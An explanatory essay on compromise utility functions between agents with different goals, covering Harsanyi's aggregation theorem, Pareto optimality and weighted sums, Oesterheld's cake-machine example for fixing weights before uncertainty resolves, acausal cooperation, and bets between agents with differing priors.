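# Maximising a Sum of Utilities as a Compromise Between Agents Who Share a World

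## Utility functions, priors and the idea of a common goal

Agents with different goals often do better if they settle on a common goal than if each pursues its own. One way to build a common goal is to put each agent's preferences on a numerical scale (a utility function), multiply each by a weight and add the results. Every agent then acts to maximise this sum, the compromise utility function, even where another agent gets most of the benefit. Research on compromise utility functions falls within decision theory and bargaining theory, which studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement. Since about 2010, there has also been a smaller literature on agents who cooperate without any means of contact.

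Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives a simple example of what agents can gain by compromising. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if this means losing most wildlife habitat. The two sides are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values on the whole future. Each side has a 50% chance of winning. Tomasik scores total victory as 100 for the winner and 0 for the loser, so each side's expected value before the race is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

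But the two sides' goals are not exactly opposed. The ecologists care more about the variety of species and large animals than about the number of termites. So the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those the ecologists would miss least, and add robot animals or simulations to offset some of the loss. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would value this outcome at 60% of an outright win. Each side then gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

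The gain from compromise depends on diminishing returns, because each side can satisfy its most important wishes first and cares less about the rest. An agent with increasing returns would rather fight. For example, if a quantity of matter M is worth M² to it, half the matter for certain is worth M²/4, while an even chance of winning all of it is worth M²/2. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

Tomasik's two sides bargain once over a single prize, whereas a compromise utility function covers every decision the agents will face, including decisions none of them can foresee. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argued that all the agents should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions to get the full gains from trade.

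### What a utility number means

In Tomasik's example, the ecologists' utility of 60 out of 100 for the deal means that they like it exactly as much as a 60% chance of total victory. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows how to build such a scale with fruit. If a person likes bananas best, coconuts least and strawberries somewhere in between, a banana gets a utility of 1 and a coconut gets 0. The strawberry's utility is the probability s at which the person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise.

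The method works for any agent whose preferences meet the four axioms of expected utility theory. The agent can compare any two gambles, and its ranking never runs in a circle. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two gambles does not reverse the agent's preference between them. No outcome is so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else however small its probability. For such an agent, the utility of a gamble is its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

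The choice of bananas and coconuts as endpoints was arbitrary. Choosing other endpoints changes every number u to au + b, where a is positive, but leaves the agent's ranking of gambles the same. As Oesterheld points out, u, 100u and 0.01u all represent the same preferences, and none is the natural one.

For a single agent this does not matter. For a sum it matters a great deal. Take two people from one of Oesterheld's examples. One likes strawberry cake four times as much as vanilla, so that her utility is 4s + v for s strawberry cakes and v vanilla cakes. The other likes both equally and has utility s + v. Whoever maximises the plain sum gives the strawberry cakes to the first person and may give the vanilla cakes to either. Now write the first person's utility as 400s + 100v. Her tastes are the same as before, but she gets every cake. Write it as 0.04s + 0.01v and she gets none. (The constant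 b is harmless, since it raises the total for every option by the same amount.)

Normalising utility functions means choosing a unit for each one, which is the same decision as choosing their weights. Making a unit one hundredth the size multiplies the utilities measured in it by 100, which affects the sum in the same way as a weight of 100.

### Priors, policies and life without a deal

Agents rarely know in advance which decisions they will face. Each starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to possible worlds before it learns which one is actual. An agent can use its prior to judge a whole policy at once, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation it might face.

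A policy that is best under the prior can still turn out badly in the actual world. Oesterheld illustrates this with counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. Under the prior, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has come up tails, paying just costs $100. An agent that pays anyway, because paying was the best policy under its prior, is updateless, and Oesterheld favours being such an agent.

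An agent decides whether to join a compromise by comparing it with the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if there is no compromise. In the race between ecologists and welfarists, that is 50 each. A compromise is acceptable to all if every agent expects at least its disagreement payoff. Tomasik's general rule for such races is that a faction with probability p of winning must get at least 100p. The 60–60 deal meets this condition at even odds, but if the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, they would want at least 80 and would reject it.

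The disagreement point is harder to identify when the agents can never meet, because there are no talks to break down. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) discusses two main candidates. In one, all the agents pursue their own goals. In the other, they choose their fallback actions to improve their bargaining position, as a negotiator does with a threat. Treutlein leaves the choice between them to future work.

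A good compromise should also be Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The race is not Pareto optimal, since both sides prefer the deal. Total victory for the ecologists is Pareto optimal, although the welfarists get 0 from it. So an outcome can be Pareto optimal even if half the parties would never have agreed to it.

### Pareto-optimal points and weighted sums

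Pareto optimality is closely tied to weighted sums, which is easiest to see on a graph. If we plot one agent's utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, every policy the two could follow together is a point, and these points form a region. The region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This is because the agents can toss a fair or biased coin to decide between two policies, which gives them expected utilities on the line between the two points. The Pareto-optimal points lie along the region's upper-right edge.

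Along any straight line that slopes down to the right, some weighted sum u₁ + θu₂ is constant, where θ is the second agent's weight relative to the first's. Sliding the line up and to the right without turning it increases the sum, so the last point it touches in the region has the highest sum. This point is Pareto optimal if both weights are positive, because any point that was better for one agent and no worse for the other would have a higher sum.

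Conversely, any Pareto-optimal point maximises some weighted sum of the two agents' utilities. The points that are better for both agents form a quadrant above and to the right of it, and none of them lies in the region. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a straight line fits between any two convex sets that do not overlap, such as the quadrant and the region. This line has to pass through the Pareto-optimal point, and it cannot slope upwards without cutting into the quadrant. Its slope gives the weights for which the point maximises the sum. Diffractor uses this in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* to work backwards from the outcome of a bargain to how much each party counted in it.

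Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *In the Pareto-optimised crowd, be sure to know your place*, plots a case with θ = 2/3. The sum is highest at (1, 2.5), where it is about 2.67. The weights also set the trade ratio, so someone who maximises this sum will give up at most two-thirds of a unit of the first agent's utility for one unit of the second's.

Without convexity, a Pareto optimal outcome may not maximise any weighted sum of the agents' utilities. Suppose the only possible outcomes give the two agents utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the agents cannot randomise. Then (4, 4) is Pareto optimal, but under any weights at least one of the other outcomes has a higher weighted sum. If the agents can toss a fair coin to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10), each has an expected utility of 5, so (4, 4) is no longer Pareto optimal.

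Some special cases still need care. Many weights lead to the same point at a corner of the region. If the edge has a straight stretch, one pair of weights can lead to many points along it, so the agents need a way to break ties. On a round region, the point where one agent gets everything it wants maximises a sum only if the other agent's weight is zero, as Armstrong agreed in reply to a reader.

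### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi arrived at weighted sums by another route in 1955. Harsanyi's subject was social welfare, as an impartial moral observer would judge it, but Oesterheld and Treutlein apply the same theorem to trade. It has two premises. The compromise ranks gambles in accordance with expected utility theory. And whenever every agent likes gamble P at least as much as gamble Q, the compromise ranks P at least as high as Q. It follows that, apart from its unit and zero point, the compromise utility function is

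u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where the λs are weights and none of them is negative.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example with two people to explain why the compromise adds utilities, rather than multiplying them or using only the utility of whoever is worst off. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and for both of them a coconut is worst and counts as zero. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the other, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other person gets a coconut. Each person has an even chance of their preferred fruit in either gamble, so both are indifferent between the gambles, and the compromise must be too. Since every outcome has probability one half and two coconuts count as zero, the value of pleasing both must equal the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob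 alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, the compromise must rank gambles as Ann does, so its value is her utility times a constant, which is her weight.

Someone who thinks it matters whether Ann and Bob end up equally well off will object to the premise that the compromise must be indifferent between two gambles whenever Ann and Bob both are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that critics have attacked both this premise and the axioms of expected utility theory. The objection is stronger in ethics than in trade. Traders want as much as they can get by their own standards, and if both are indifferent between two gambles, neither has a reason to give anything up to get one rather than the other.

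The signs of the weights depend on the exact form of the second premise. Danan et al., in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, state a version in which the compromise only has to be indifferent where all the agents are indifferent. This is enough for a weighted sum, but it allows negative weights, so a gain for some agent could count as a loss. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, note that the weights are all positive if the compromise must also prefer P whenever one agent prefers it and no agent objects.

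Oesterheld remarks that Harsanyi's 1955 proof contains an error, and that others have since published correct proofs. The error seems to have been an unstated assumption. According to d'Aspremont and Mongin, Harsanyi assumed that for each individual there is some pair of gambles between which only that individual has a preference. Later proofs do not need this condition, but it makes the weights unique. Without it, two agents could have identical utility functions, and shifting weight from one to the other would not change the sum. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) report that social choice theorists took a long time to become dissatisfied with the mathematics, and that the new proofs and an alleged counterexample mostly date from after 1979.

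None of this settles what the weights should be. Oesterheld notes that even a "compromise" with all the weight on one agent meets the theorem's conditions. The ecologists and welfarists show how much depends on the choice:

| Outcome | Ecologists | Welfarists | Sum with weights 1 and 1 | Sum with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecologists win | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Welfarists win | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
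| Race at even odds | 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| The deal | 60 | 60 | 120 | 180 |

With equal weights, the deal has the highest sum. If we double the ecologists' weight, or score their victory as 200 instead of 100, their total victory has the highest sum. Welfarists who had promised to maximise that sum would then have to hand over the prize and get 0, whereas they would have got an expected 50 from the race.

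d'Aspremont and Mongin derive equal weights by adding the requirement that swapping the individuals' names makes no difference. But the requirement applies to utility numbers, so somebody has to choose the units of those numbers before the weights can be set equal.

### Three senses of a shared world

Agents may share a world in the sense that they give it the same prior probability. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the odds of each gamble. Two people who disagree about the odds may both welcome a bet because each expects to win it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that society need not endorse such a unanimous choice, because it rests on contradictory beliefs. A rule that respects every unanimous choice is incompatible with weighted averages of both beliefs and tastes, so they apply the rule only to choices on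 which beliefs agree. Treutlein assumes a common prior and lists relaxing that assumption as an important task.

Agents may also share a world in the sense that both care about what happens in it. Nobody can do an agent a favour in a place the agent does not care about, and Oesterheld lists such concern among the preconditions for cooperation over great distances. An agent can care about a place without having any contact with it. An article on the forum LessWrong gives the example of people who are upset that an archaeological treasure in a distant country was destroyed, even as other reports suggest that it never existed.

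Finally, two agents may share a world in the sense that both exist in it. An agent with no sign of a partner can only estimate the probability that one exists.

Any of these can hold without the others. A person can care about a world in which they were never born, and may once have thought it likely. Someone else may live in a world they would have given a one-in-a-thousand chance.

### Keeping a deal without a contract

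Agents who cannot reach each other cannot enforce a deal through courts or retaliation, but they may still have reason to keep it if they reason alike. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined 20 players who cannot communicate. Each can either add $2 to the payoff of every other player or take $5. Taking the $5 is better for a player whatever the others do, but each player gets $38 if all of them give and only $5 if all of them take. A player who knows that the others think the same way can expect them to make the same choice, and so has reason to give. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

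Precommitment can also lead to cooperation. In Oesterheld's variant of the game, the players will be exact copies of one person, made overnight. If that person firmly resolves today to cooperate, the copies will all cooperate tomorrow, by ordinary cause and effect.

The third way is mutual prediction, the basis of acausal trade, in which agents benefit each other without any contact. As LessWrong describes it, each agent cooperates because it expects the other to predict its behaviour well. Backing out at the last moment does not help, since a good predictor would have foreseen it. Treutlein sees no sharp distinction between mutual prediction and reliance on similar reasoning, but thinks that trade by mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

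Causal decision theorists dispute the argument from similarity. They count only what a decision causes, so they still consider taking the $5 correct. The argument can also fail when a player knows what the others will do. In another of Oesterheld's variants, a player learns from a reliable source that 18 of the other 19 will take the money. The player's own choice is then hardly evidence of what the others will do, and the reason to give disappears unless the player had committed to giving beforehand.

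### Where the proposal comes from

Harsanyi developed the mathematics of the weighted sum for another purpose, and Armstrong applied it to agents who bargain before they know what they will be bargaining over. The 2011 post recalls his earlier result that two players about to face an unknown game should fix a weight θ in advance and maximise u₁ + θu₂, rather than apply a standard bargaining solution once they see the game. He was less confident about how to choose θ. In *Gains from trade* he wrote that every method of weighting had its problems, and that a powerful party would not accept one that ignored power.

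Oesterheld's 2017 paper applied the idea to agents in far-apart regions of a very large universe, where many might reason alike but could never meet. Treutlein modelled the same situation formally in 2018 and revised the model in 2023. Treutlein agrees that all agents have to maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, but would use bargaining theory to choose the outcome first and then work out the weights from it. If agents first fix the weights by a general rule, one of them may end up worse off than with no deal.

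## A cake machine of unknown flavour: why the sum is best before the facts are known

In an example from Oesterheld, two agents both have good reason to agree to maximise an equal-weight sum of their utilities, but one of them loses by it a day later. On day two, each agent will receive two buttons that control a distant cake machine, and can press only one. The first button sends some cake to the agent who presses it. The second sends 20% more cake to the other agent. The machine makes only strawberry cake or only vanilla cake, and the agents will find out which when they get the buttons.

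Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. If agent i receives an amount sᵢ of strawberry cake and vᵢ of vanilla cake, agent 1's utility is u₁ = 2s₁ + v₁ and agent 2's is u₂ = s₂ + 2v₂. The agents cannot communicate, but they think in exactly the same way about problems of this kind, so they can both decide on day one how they will choose on day two.

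Oesterheld does not specify the odds or the amount of cake. Suppose that the smaller amount is one cake, so the larger is 1.2 cakes, and that both agents think the two flavours are equally likely.

### What each policy is worth on day one

Without a deal, each agent sends itself one cake. Agent 1 gets a utility of 2 from a strawberry cake or 1 from a vanilla cake, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Agent 2 gets 1 from strawberry or 2 from vanilla, so its expected utility is also 1.5.

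Given the 20% bonus, an obvious deal is for each agent to always send its cake to the other. Each then receives 1.2 cakes whatever the flavour, for an expected utility of 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8.

Both agents do better still if they maximise u₁ + u₂. If the machine turns out to make strawberry cake, agent 1 keeps its cake, because that adds 2 to the sum, while sending 1.2 cakes to agent 2 would add only 1.2. Agent 2 sends 1.2 cakes to agent 1, because that adds 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, while keeping a cake would add only 1. Agent 1 ends up with 2.2 strawberry cakes, which are worth 4.4 to it, and agent 2 ends up with nothing. If the machine makes vanilla cake, the utilities are reversed. On day one each agent therefore expects a utility of 0.5 × 4.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.2.

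Both agents do better under all-or-nothing than under mutual giving. If the cake is vanilla, switching to all-or-nothing means agent 1 loses the 1.2 cakes that agent 2 would have sent it, which are worth 1.2 to agent 1. If the cake is strawberry, agent 1 keeps a cake worth 2 that it would otherwise have sent away. The two flavours are equally likely, so agent 1 gains 0.4 on average, which is the difference between 2.2 under all-or-nothing and 1.8 under mutual giving. Agent 2 makes the same exchange with the flavours reversed. Each agent gives up its claim to the flavour it likes less in return for the flavour it likes more, and they can only make this exchange while neither knows which flavour is coming.

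The policy is also riskier than mutual giving, but that gives a risk-averse agent no further reason to object, because its utility function already reflects its attitude to gambles. If an agent soon tired of cake, its utility would not rise linearly with the amount of cake, and maximising the sum might then mean sharing the cake more evenly.

### Why both agents cannot have more than 2.2

Whatever the flavour, the agent who likes it less can add at most 2.4 to the sum of utilities with its one press, and the agent who likes it more can add at most 2. The sum therefore never exceeds 4.4, so the agents' expected utilities cannot add up to more than 4.4 under any policy, including randomised ones. If their expected utilities are equal, each is at most 2.2. Only the policy that maximises the sum gives them 2.2 each, because that requires a sum of 4.4 with either flavour, and for each flavour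 only one pair of button presses achieves it.

Agent 1 would do best if both agents sent it everything, which would be worth 0.5 × 4.4 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 3.3 to it, more than it gets under the equal-weight sum. Agent 2 would refuse, because it would get nothing under that policy and can have 1.5 by keeping its own cake.

| Policy | If strawberry (agent 1, agent 2) | If vanilla (agent 1, agent 2) | Expected on day one (agent 1, agent 2) |
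|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Each always gives to the other | 2.4, 1.2 | 1.2, 2.4 | 1.8, 1.8 |
| Maximise u₁ + u₂ | 4.4, 0 | 0, 4.4 | 2.2, 2.2 |
| Maximise 2u₁ + u₂ | 4.4, 0 | 1.2, 2.4 | 2.8, 1.2 |
| Everything goes to agent 1 | 4.4, 0 | 2.2, 0 | 3.3, 0 |

Agent 1 could also make a more modest demand. Suppose the agents follow the equal-weight policy, except that when the cake is vanilla, agent 2 sends its share to agent 1 with probability 0.6. Agent 1 then expects 2.56 and agent 2 expects 1.6, which is still more than agent 2 would get without a deal. So agent 2's disagreement point does not rule out every policy that agent 1 would prefer.

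The symmetry of the case rules them out. The agents think alike and start from mirror-image positions, so if agent 1 concludes that it should hold out for a larger share, agent 2 concludes the same about itself. If both hold out far enough, each sends cake only to itself and they are back at 1.5. The policies they can reach together are those that treat them alike, and of these the equal-weight sum is best for both. It also meets Oesterheld's proposed condition for a neutral compromise, that everyone should expect the same gain from it, since each agent here expects to gain 0.7 over no deal. Two agents who reasoned differently, or whose positions were less alike, could agree about the odds and still disagree about which weights to use.

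The agents press the same buttons as they do under equal weights whenever the weight on u₁ is between 0.6 and about 1.67 times the weight on u₂. If the weight on u₁ is twice the weight on u₂, agent 2 sends its vanilla cake to agent 1. Agent 2's expected utility then falls to 1.2, and it would rather have no deal.

### How far the odds can move

Let q be the probability that both agents give to strawberry. With no deal, agent 1 expects 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, and agent 2 expects q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q. Under the equal-weight sum, agent 1 expects 4.4q and agent 2 expects 4.4(1 − q).

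Agent 1 expects more from the equal-weight sum than from no deal if 4.4q > 1 + q, so q must be above 1/3.4, or about 0.29. Agent 2 expects more from it if 4.4(1 − q) > 2 − q, so q must be below 2.4/3.4, or about 0.71. Between these limits, both agents have reason to accept the equal-weight sum over no deal. The range is narrower if the alternative is mutual giving. Agent 1 expects 1.2(1 + q) from mutual giving, so it prefers the equal-weight sum only if q is above 0.375. Agent 2 prefers the sum only if q is below 0.625.

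When the probability of strawberry is outside the range from 0.29 to 0.71, equal weights fail, but other weights fixed in advance may still work. If both agents put the probability at 0.2, agent 1 expects 0.88 under equal weights, less than the 1.2 it would get alone. If they instead double agent 1's weight and maximise 2u₁ + u₂, agent 1 gets all the cake if it is strawberry, and each agent sends its cake to the other if it is vanilla. Agent 1 now expects 0.2 × 4.4 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.84, and agent 2 expects 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92, against the 1.8 it would get alone. Both gain, but the weights differ from those that suited even odds, so the weights agents can accept depend on their prior as well as their tastes.

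These figures assume that the two agents agree on the value of q. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that if their priors differ, the weights in a Pareto optimal policy shift over time towards whichever agent predicted better.

### What happens when the agents learn the flavour

On day two the buttons arrive, and the agents learn that the machine makes vanilla cake. Under the equal-weight sum, agent 1 sends 1.2 cakes to agent 2, and agent 2 keeps its own cake. Agent 1 gets nothing, whereas without a deal it would have had a cake worth 1.

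Oesterheld suggests that 2u₁ + u₂ may now look like the more natural compromise. Agent 2 gets twice as much utility as agent 1 from a vanilla cake, so giving u₁ double weight makes the cake count equally whoever eats it. Each agent then gives cake to the other, because the machine delivers more that way. Agent 1 gets 1.2 and agent 2 gets 2.4, each 20% more than with no deal.

Judged from day two alone, there is nothing wrong with this. Once the flavour is certain, mutual giving is Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for one agent without being worse for the other. But if the agents would rescale for vanilla, the same reasoning would lead them to rescale for strawberry, maximise u₁ + 2u₂, and give to each other in that case too. Planning to rescale on day two therefore means always giving to each other, which on day one is worth 1.8 to each agent instead of 2.2. They can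 get 2.2 only if both will actually go without cake when the flavour is the wrong one.

Both agents lose 0.4 because they use one pair of rescaled weights for vanilla and another for strawberry. Either pair would give a Pareto optimal policy if they used it for both flavours. If they fixed 2u₁ + u₂ on day one, for example, the policy would be worth 2.8 to agent 1 and 1.2 to agent 2, though agent 2 would not agree to it at even odds.

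Oesterheld concludes that the agents should fix the weights early and commit to keeping them. On day one, each agent prefers this commitment, even though it knows it may well end up with less than it would have had alone. Whether agent 1 should still send its cake after learning that the flavour is vanilla is a separate question. An updateless agent would send it.

The economics paper *Bargaining over risky assets* describes a similar reason for settling early. Its parties own assets with uncertain dividends and can insure each other against bad results. As they learn more about the dividends, some contracts that both would once have signed become bad for one of them, until no mutually acceptable contract is left. Knowing this, they agree early, even though they are not impatient and the assets do not shrink while they talk. The cake agents are not insuring each other, since their deal makes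 each agent's result more variable. But they also need to agree before they learn the flavour, because agent 1 has no selfish reason to sign the day-one deal once it knows the cake is vanilla.

### Armstrong's argument about unknown games

As Oesterheld acknowledges, Stuart Armstrong had used a similar game to make a similar point. Armstrong's two players can take €1 and €3, €2 each, or €3 and €1, or they can choose an option that gives one player an aircraft carrier and the other nothing. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

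The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a standard way to settle such a game, gives each player the same fraction of the most it could hope for. The player who could have the carrier gets roughly a 50% chance of it, and the other player gets roughly a 50% chance of €3. Suppose the players have to choose a bargaining rule before they learn which of them could have the carrier. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each has about a 25% chance of getting the carrier and about a 25% chance of getting €3. If they agree instead that whoever can have the carrier takes it, each has a 50% chance of getting it. Both prefer this agreement, although the player who turns out not to have the option will get nothing.

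Armstrong then proved the general result behind his advice to fix a positive weight θ in advance and maximise u₁ + θu₂ in whichever game comes up. If the players agree on the probability of each game, the outcome is Pareto optimal under their shared prior. Any policy that gave both players a higher expected utility would also have a higher expected value of u₁ + θu₂. This expected value is the average of the sums in each game, weighted by the games' probabilities, so the other policy would need a higher sum in at least one game. That is impossible, because the players already maximise the sum in every game.

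Conversely, a policy that is Pareto optimal across all the games together must maximise the same weighted sum in every game that might come up. By the earlier argument about lines and convex regions, such a policy maximises some weighted sum u₁ + θu₂ overall. If it did not maximise that sum in one of these games, the players could switch to a better outcome in that game and leave the rest unchanged. The overall sum would then rise, which is impossible because it was already at its maximum.

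The cake machine amounts to two games, one for each flavour. Rescaling means weighting u₁ twice as heavily as u₂ in the vanilla game and half as heavily in the strawberry game. Two agents who press the buttons this way are not maximising any single sum across both flavours, so by Armstrong's result both could do better. The same is true if they use a standard bargaining solution on day two. Their positions in the vanilla game are identical when measured in cakes instead of utility, and both the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains, recommend mutual giving. Each rule is reasonable for an agent that knows it will play only one game. An agent that applies either rule separately to each flavour expects 1.8.

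The theorem holds for every positive θ, so it doesn't determine which one to choose. Armstrong accepted that the players would have to bargain over θ, and that they could use one of the standard solutions for that single bargain. The cake agents don't have this problem because their positions are symmetrical on day one.

Long before Armstrong, the economist Roger Myerson proved a closely related theorem in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981). He showed that a rule for choosing among allocations of utility must maximise a sum of utilities if it is Pareto optimal and linear. Linearity means that people get the same expected utilities whether they apply the rule before or after the uncertainty resolves. The equal-weight sum passes this test in the cake machine, because the agents press the same buttons for each flavour whenever they do the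 calculation. Kalai–Smorodinsky fails it, because the agents would expect 2.2 each if they applied it on day one and 1.8 each if they waited.

Myerson considered a weaker condition, concavity, which in the same setting requires only that nobody should lose by deciding early. Together with Pareto optimality and a requirement that unchosen options should not affect the choice, concavity allows one other kind of rule, the egalitarian kind. For example, a rule that equalises the agents' gains over no deal picks the same policy as the equal-weight sum on day one, when each agent gains 0.7, but gives each agent a gain of only about 0.26 on day two. So agents who wanted to share the gains equally would still have reason to decide on day one, before learning the flavour.

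The players still need a way to break ties, for instance when they have €10 to divide and both value each euro equally. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) showed that, for two people, a rule is linear and never passes over an option that would make both better off if and only if it maximises a weighted sum and breaks ties in an egalitarian way.

### Why new facts might change the weights little in practice

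The case for early weights looks dramatic with the cake machine because the whole outcome depends on one fact. Armstrong's result also applies to players who expect to play several games in a row, if the games are independent. A game for a left shoe followed by a game for the right one would not be independent, because a player who has won the left shoe will value the right one more. With many games, a player who keeps to fixed weights is much less likely to regret it.

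Suppose there are ten cake machines, and a separate coin toss decides the flavour of each. Under the equal-weight sum, agent 1 does worse than it would alone only if two or fewer of the ten make strawberry cake, which has about a 5% chance of happening. If agent 1 learns that the first machine makes vanilla cake, it still expects 9 × 2.2 = 19.8 from the other nine. Without a deal, it would expect 1 + 9 × 1.5 = 14.5 from all ten. Agent 1 therefore still has a selfish reason to stay in the deal, despite losing on the first machine.

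Oesterheld gives a similar reason for thinking that the weights would not shift much between agents in far-apart regions of a very large universe, once they had taken a few basic factors into account. To revise its estimate of what the whole compromise is worth, an agent would need broad and reliable knowledge of the decisions its partners face elsewhere and of how those decisions affect each set of values, which nobody has. An agent may learn that certain weights work against it in its own region, but the same weights may not work against it in other regions.

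Oesterheld adds that many opportunities to do good may depend on considerations nobody has thought of yet, or on unsolved problems in physics. Examples include whether new universes can be created in a laboratory and whether there is suffering in fundamental physical processes. This supports the view that agents know too little now to revise their weights. It is less reassuring about the future, because a discovery in fundamental physics could hold in every region at once. Making it would be like learning that all ten machines make the same flavour, and the agents who lost by it could not count on making up their losses elsewhere.

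Oesterheld thinks information that would greatly shift the weights could be harmful, and that it is important to persuade cooperating agents to become updateless before they come across it. This advice follows from the cake machine example, where both agents lose 0.4 in expectation if either flavour would make them reopen the deal. How often real agents would meet such information is a matter of judgement, and Oesterheld gives no estimate.

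### Agents that settle the weights at startup

If it is better to fix the weights before learning anything relevant, the ideal time might be before an agent has learned anything at all. This idea came up in a discussion of Skalse's (2018) post *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*. Skalse's example is a program with a goal such as "gain resources". If two copies run in the same environment, each tries to get the resources for itself, so they pursue different outcomes although their code is identical.

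The commenter cousin_it replied that this would only happen to agents that were not very smart. A very smart agent would rewrite its goal at startup, before making any observations, to a sum of all the copies' selfish utilities, each weighted by the prior probability of being that copy. Both copies would do this because they are identical at that point.

A program facing the cake machine might not yet know whether it will be agent 1 or agent 2. If it gives each an even chance, it maximises ½u₁ + ½u₂, which leads to the same choices as u₁ + u₂, and its expected utility is 2.2. Harsanyi used a similar argument for equal weights in ethics, in which people choose principles from an "original position" where they do not know who they will be. The agents in Oesterheld's example, however, know their own tastes from the beginning and are ignorant only of the flavour.

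The difference matters when the probabilities are unequal. If the program gives itself a two-thirds chance of being agent 1, it will maximise 2u₁ + u₂. Its expected utility is ⅔ × 2.8 + ⅓ × 1.2, or about 2.27, compared with 2.2 from equal weights. But the copy that turns out to be agent 2 expects only 1.2 before it learns the flavour, which is less than the 1.5 it would have had with no deal. So a sum that is best for an agent that does not know who it is may be unacceptable to one of the agents it might become.

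In reply to cousin_it, Skalse pointed out that any agents with different preferences have reason to cooperate if enforcing cooperation takes fewer resources than conflict, and that a shared utility function might be an efficient way to do it. By the same argument, we should rarely expect two very intelligent agents to have different utility functions, whether or not they have the same code. cousin_it thought that identical code made a real difference. Before they observe anything, the copies are bound to reason identically, so they hardly need to trade and only have to make their preferences updateless. Trade between agents with different code is much harder, and cousin_it said that nobody could yet formalise it.

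Another commenter, Chris van Merwijk, doubted that many actual agents could do this. An agent might need an external device to reprogram itself, and might have to make observations to use it. It might not know that it had copies. Many kinds of agent also could not change their goals without large changes to how they work. Two human sociopaths, for instance, would need considerable changes to their brains before they could care about the average of their interests. cousin_it agreed that the argument was mostly about idealised updateless agents, not humans.

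## Ann and Bill bet on the oil price: what changes when priors differ

Ann and Bill have the same tastes but disagree about the odds, which is the reverse of the cake machine case. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, give each of them a dollar and suppose that each values every extra dollar equally. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. They agree that Ann will take both dollars if the price is above $100 and Bill will take them otherwise. Each expects 2/3 × $2, or about $1.33, by their own odds, compared with $1 without the bet.

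The bet only redistributes Ann and Bill's $2, whatever the oil price, so if they had the same prior, their expected payoffs would add up to $2. Their expected payoffs add up to $2.67 only because they calculate them with different probabilities.

The unweighted sum of Ann's and Bill's utilities is 2 whoever holds the money, so maximising it gives them no reason to bet. If one of them has a higher weight, the weighted sum is highest when that person gets both dollars, whichever oil price occurs. So using the same weights in every situation, which was the right rule for the cake machine, does not lead Ann and Bill to the policy they both prefer.

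### Weights that depend on the world

Let pᵢ(w) be the prior probability that agent i gives to world w, and let uᵢ(w) be the utility that agent i gets in w under some policy. Agent i judges the policy by its own prior, so its expected utility is the sum of pᵢ(w) · uᵢ(w) over all worlds. The earlier argument about lines and convex regions still works for these expected utilities, and *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* uses it to show that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the agents' expected utilities, each calculated with that agent's own prior. Written out in full, this is the sum over all agents i and all worlds w of

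λᵢ · pᵢ(w) · uᵢ(w).

Suppose the agents can tell which world they are in before they act, and each agent's utility in a world depends only on what happens there. They can then choose their actions for each world separately, so they maximise the whole sum by maximising λ₁p₁(w)u₁(w) + λ₂p₂(w)u₂(w) in each world w, where agent i's utility has weight λᵢpᵢ(w). If both agents give w the same prior probability, it multiplies both terms equally and doesn't affect the choice, so they can maximise λ₁u₁(w) + λ₂u₂(w) instead.

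With equal λs, Ann's weight is 2/3 and Bill's is 1/3 if the oil price is high, so Ann gets both dollars. If the price is low, the weights are reversed and Bill gets both, which matches the bet. The same holds for any λs that differ by less than a factor of two. If they differ by more, one person gets both dollars at either price, and the other would rather keep their own dollar.

Two agents can disagree about a great deal and still have equal weights in the actual world. Suppose there are three possible worlds and the λs are equal:

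| World | Agent 1's prior | Agent 2's prior | Weights on u₁ and u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1:1 |
| Two | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3:1 |
| Three | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1:3 |

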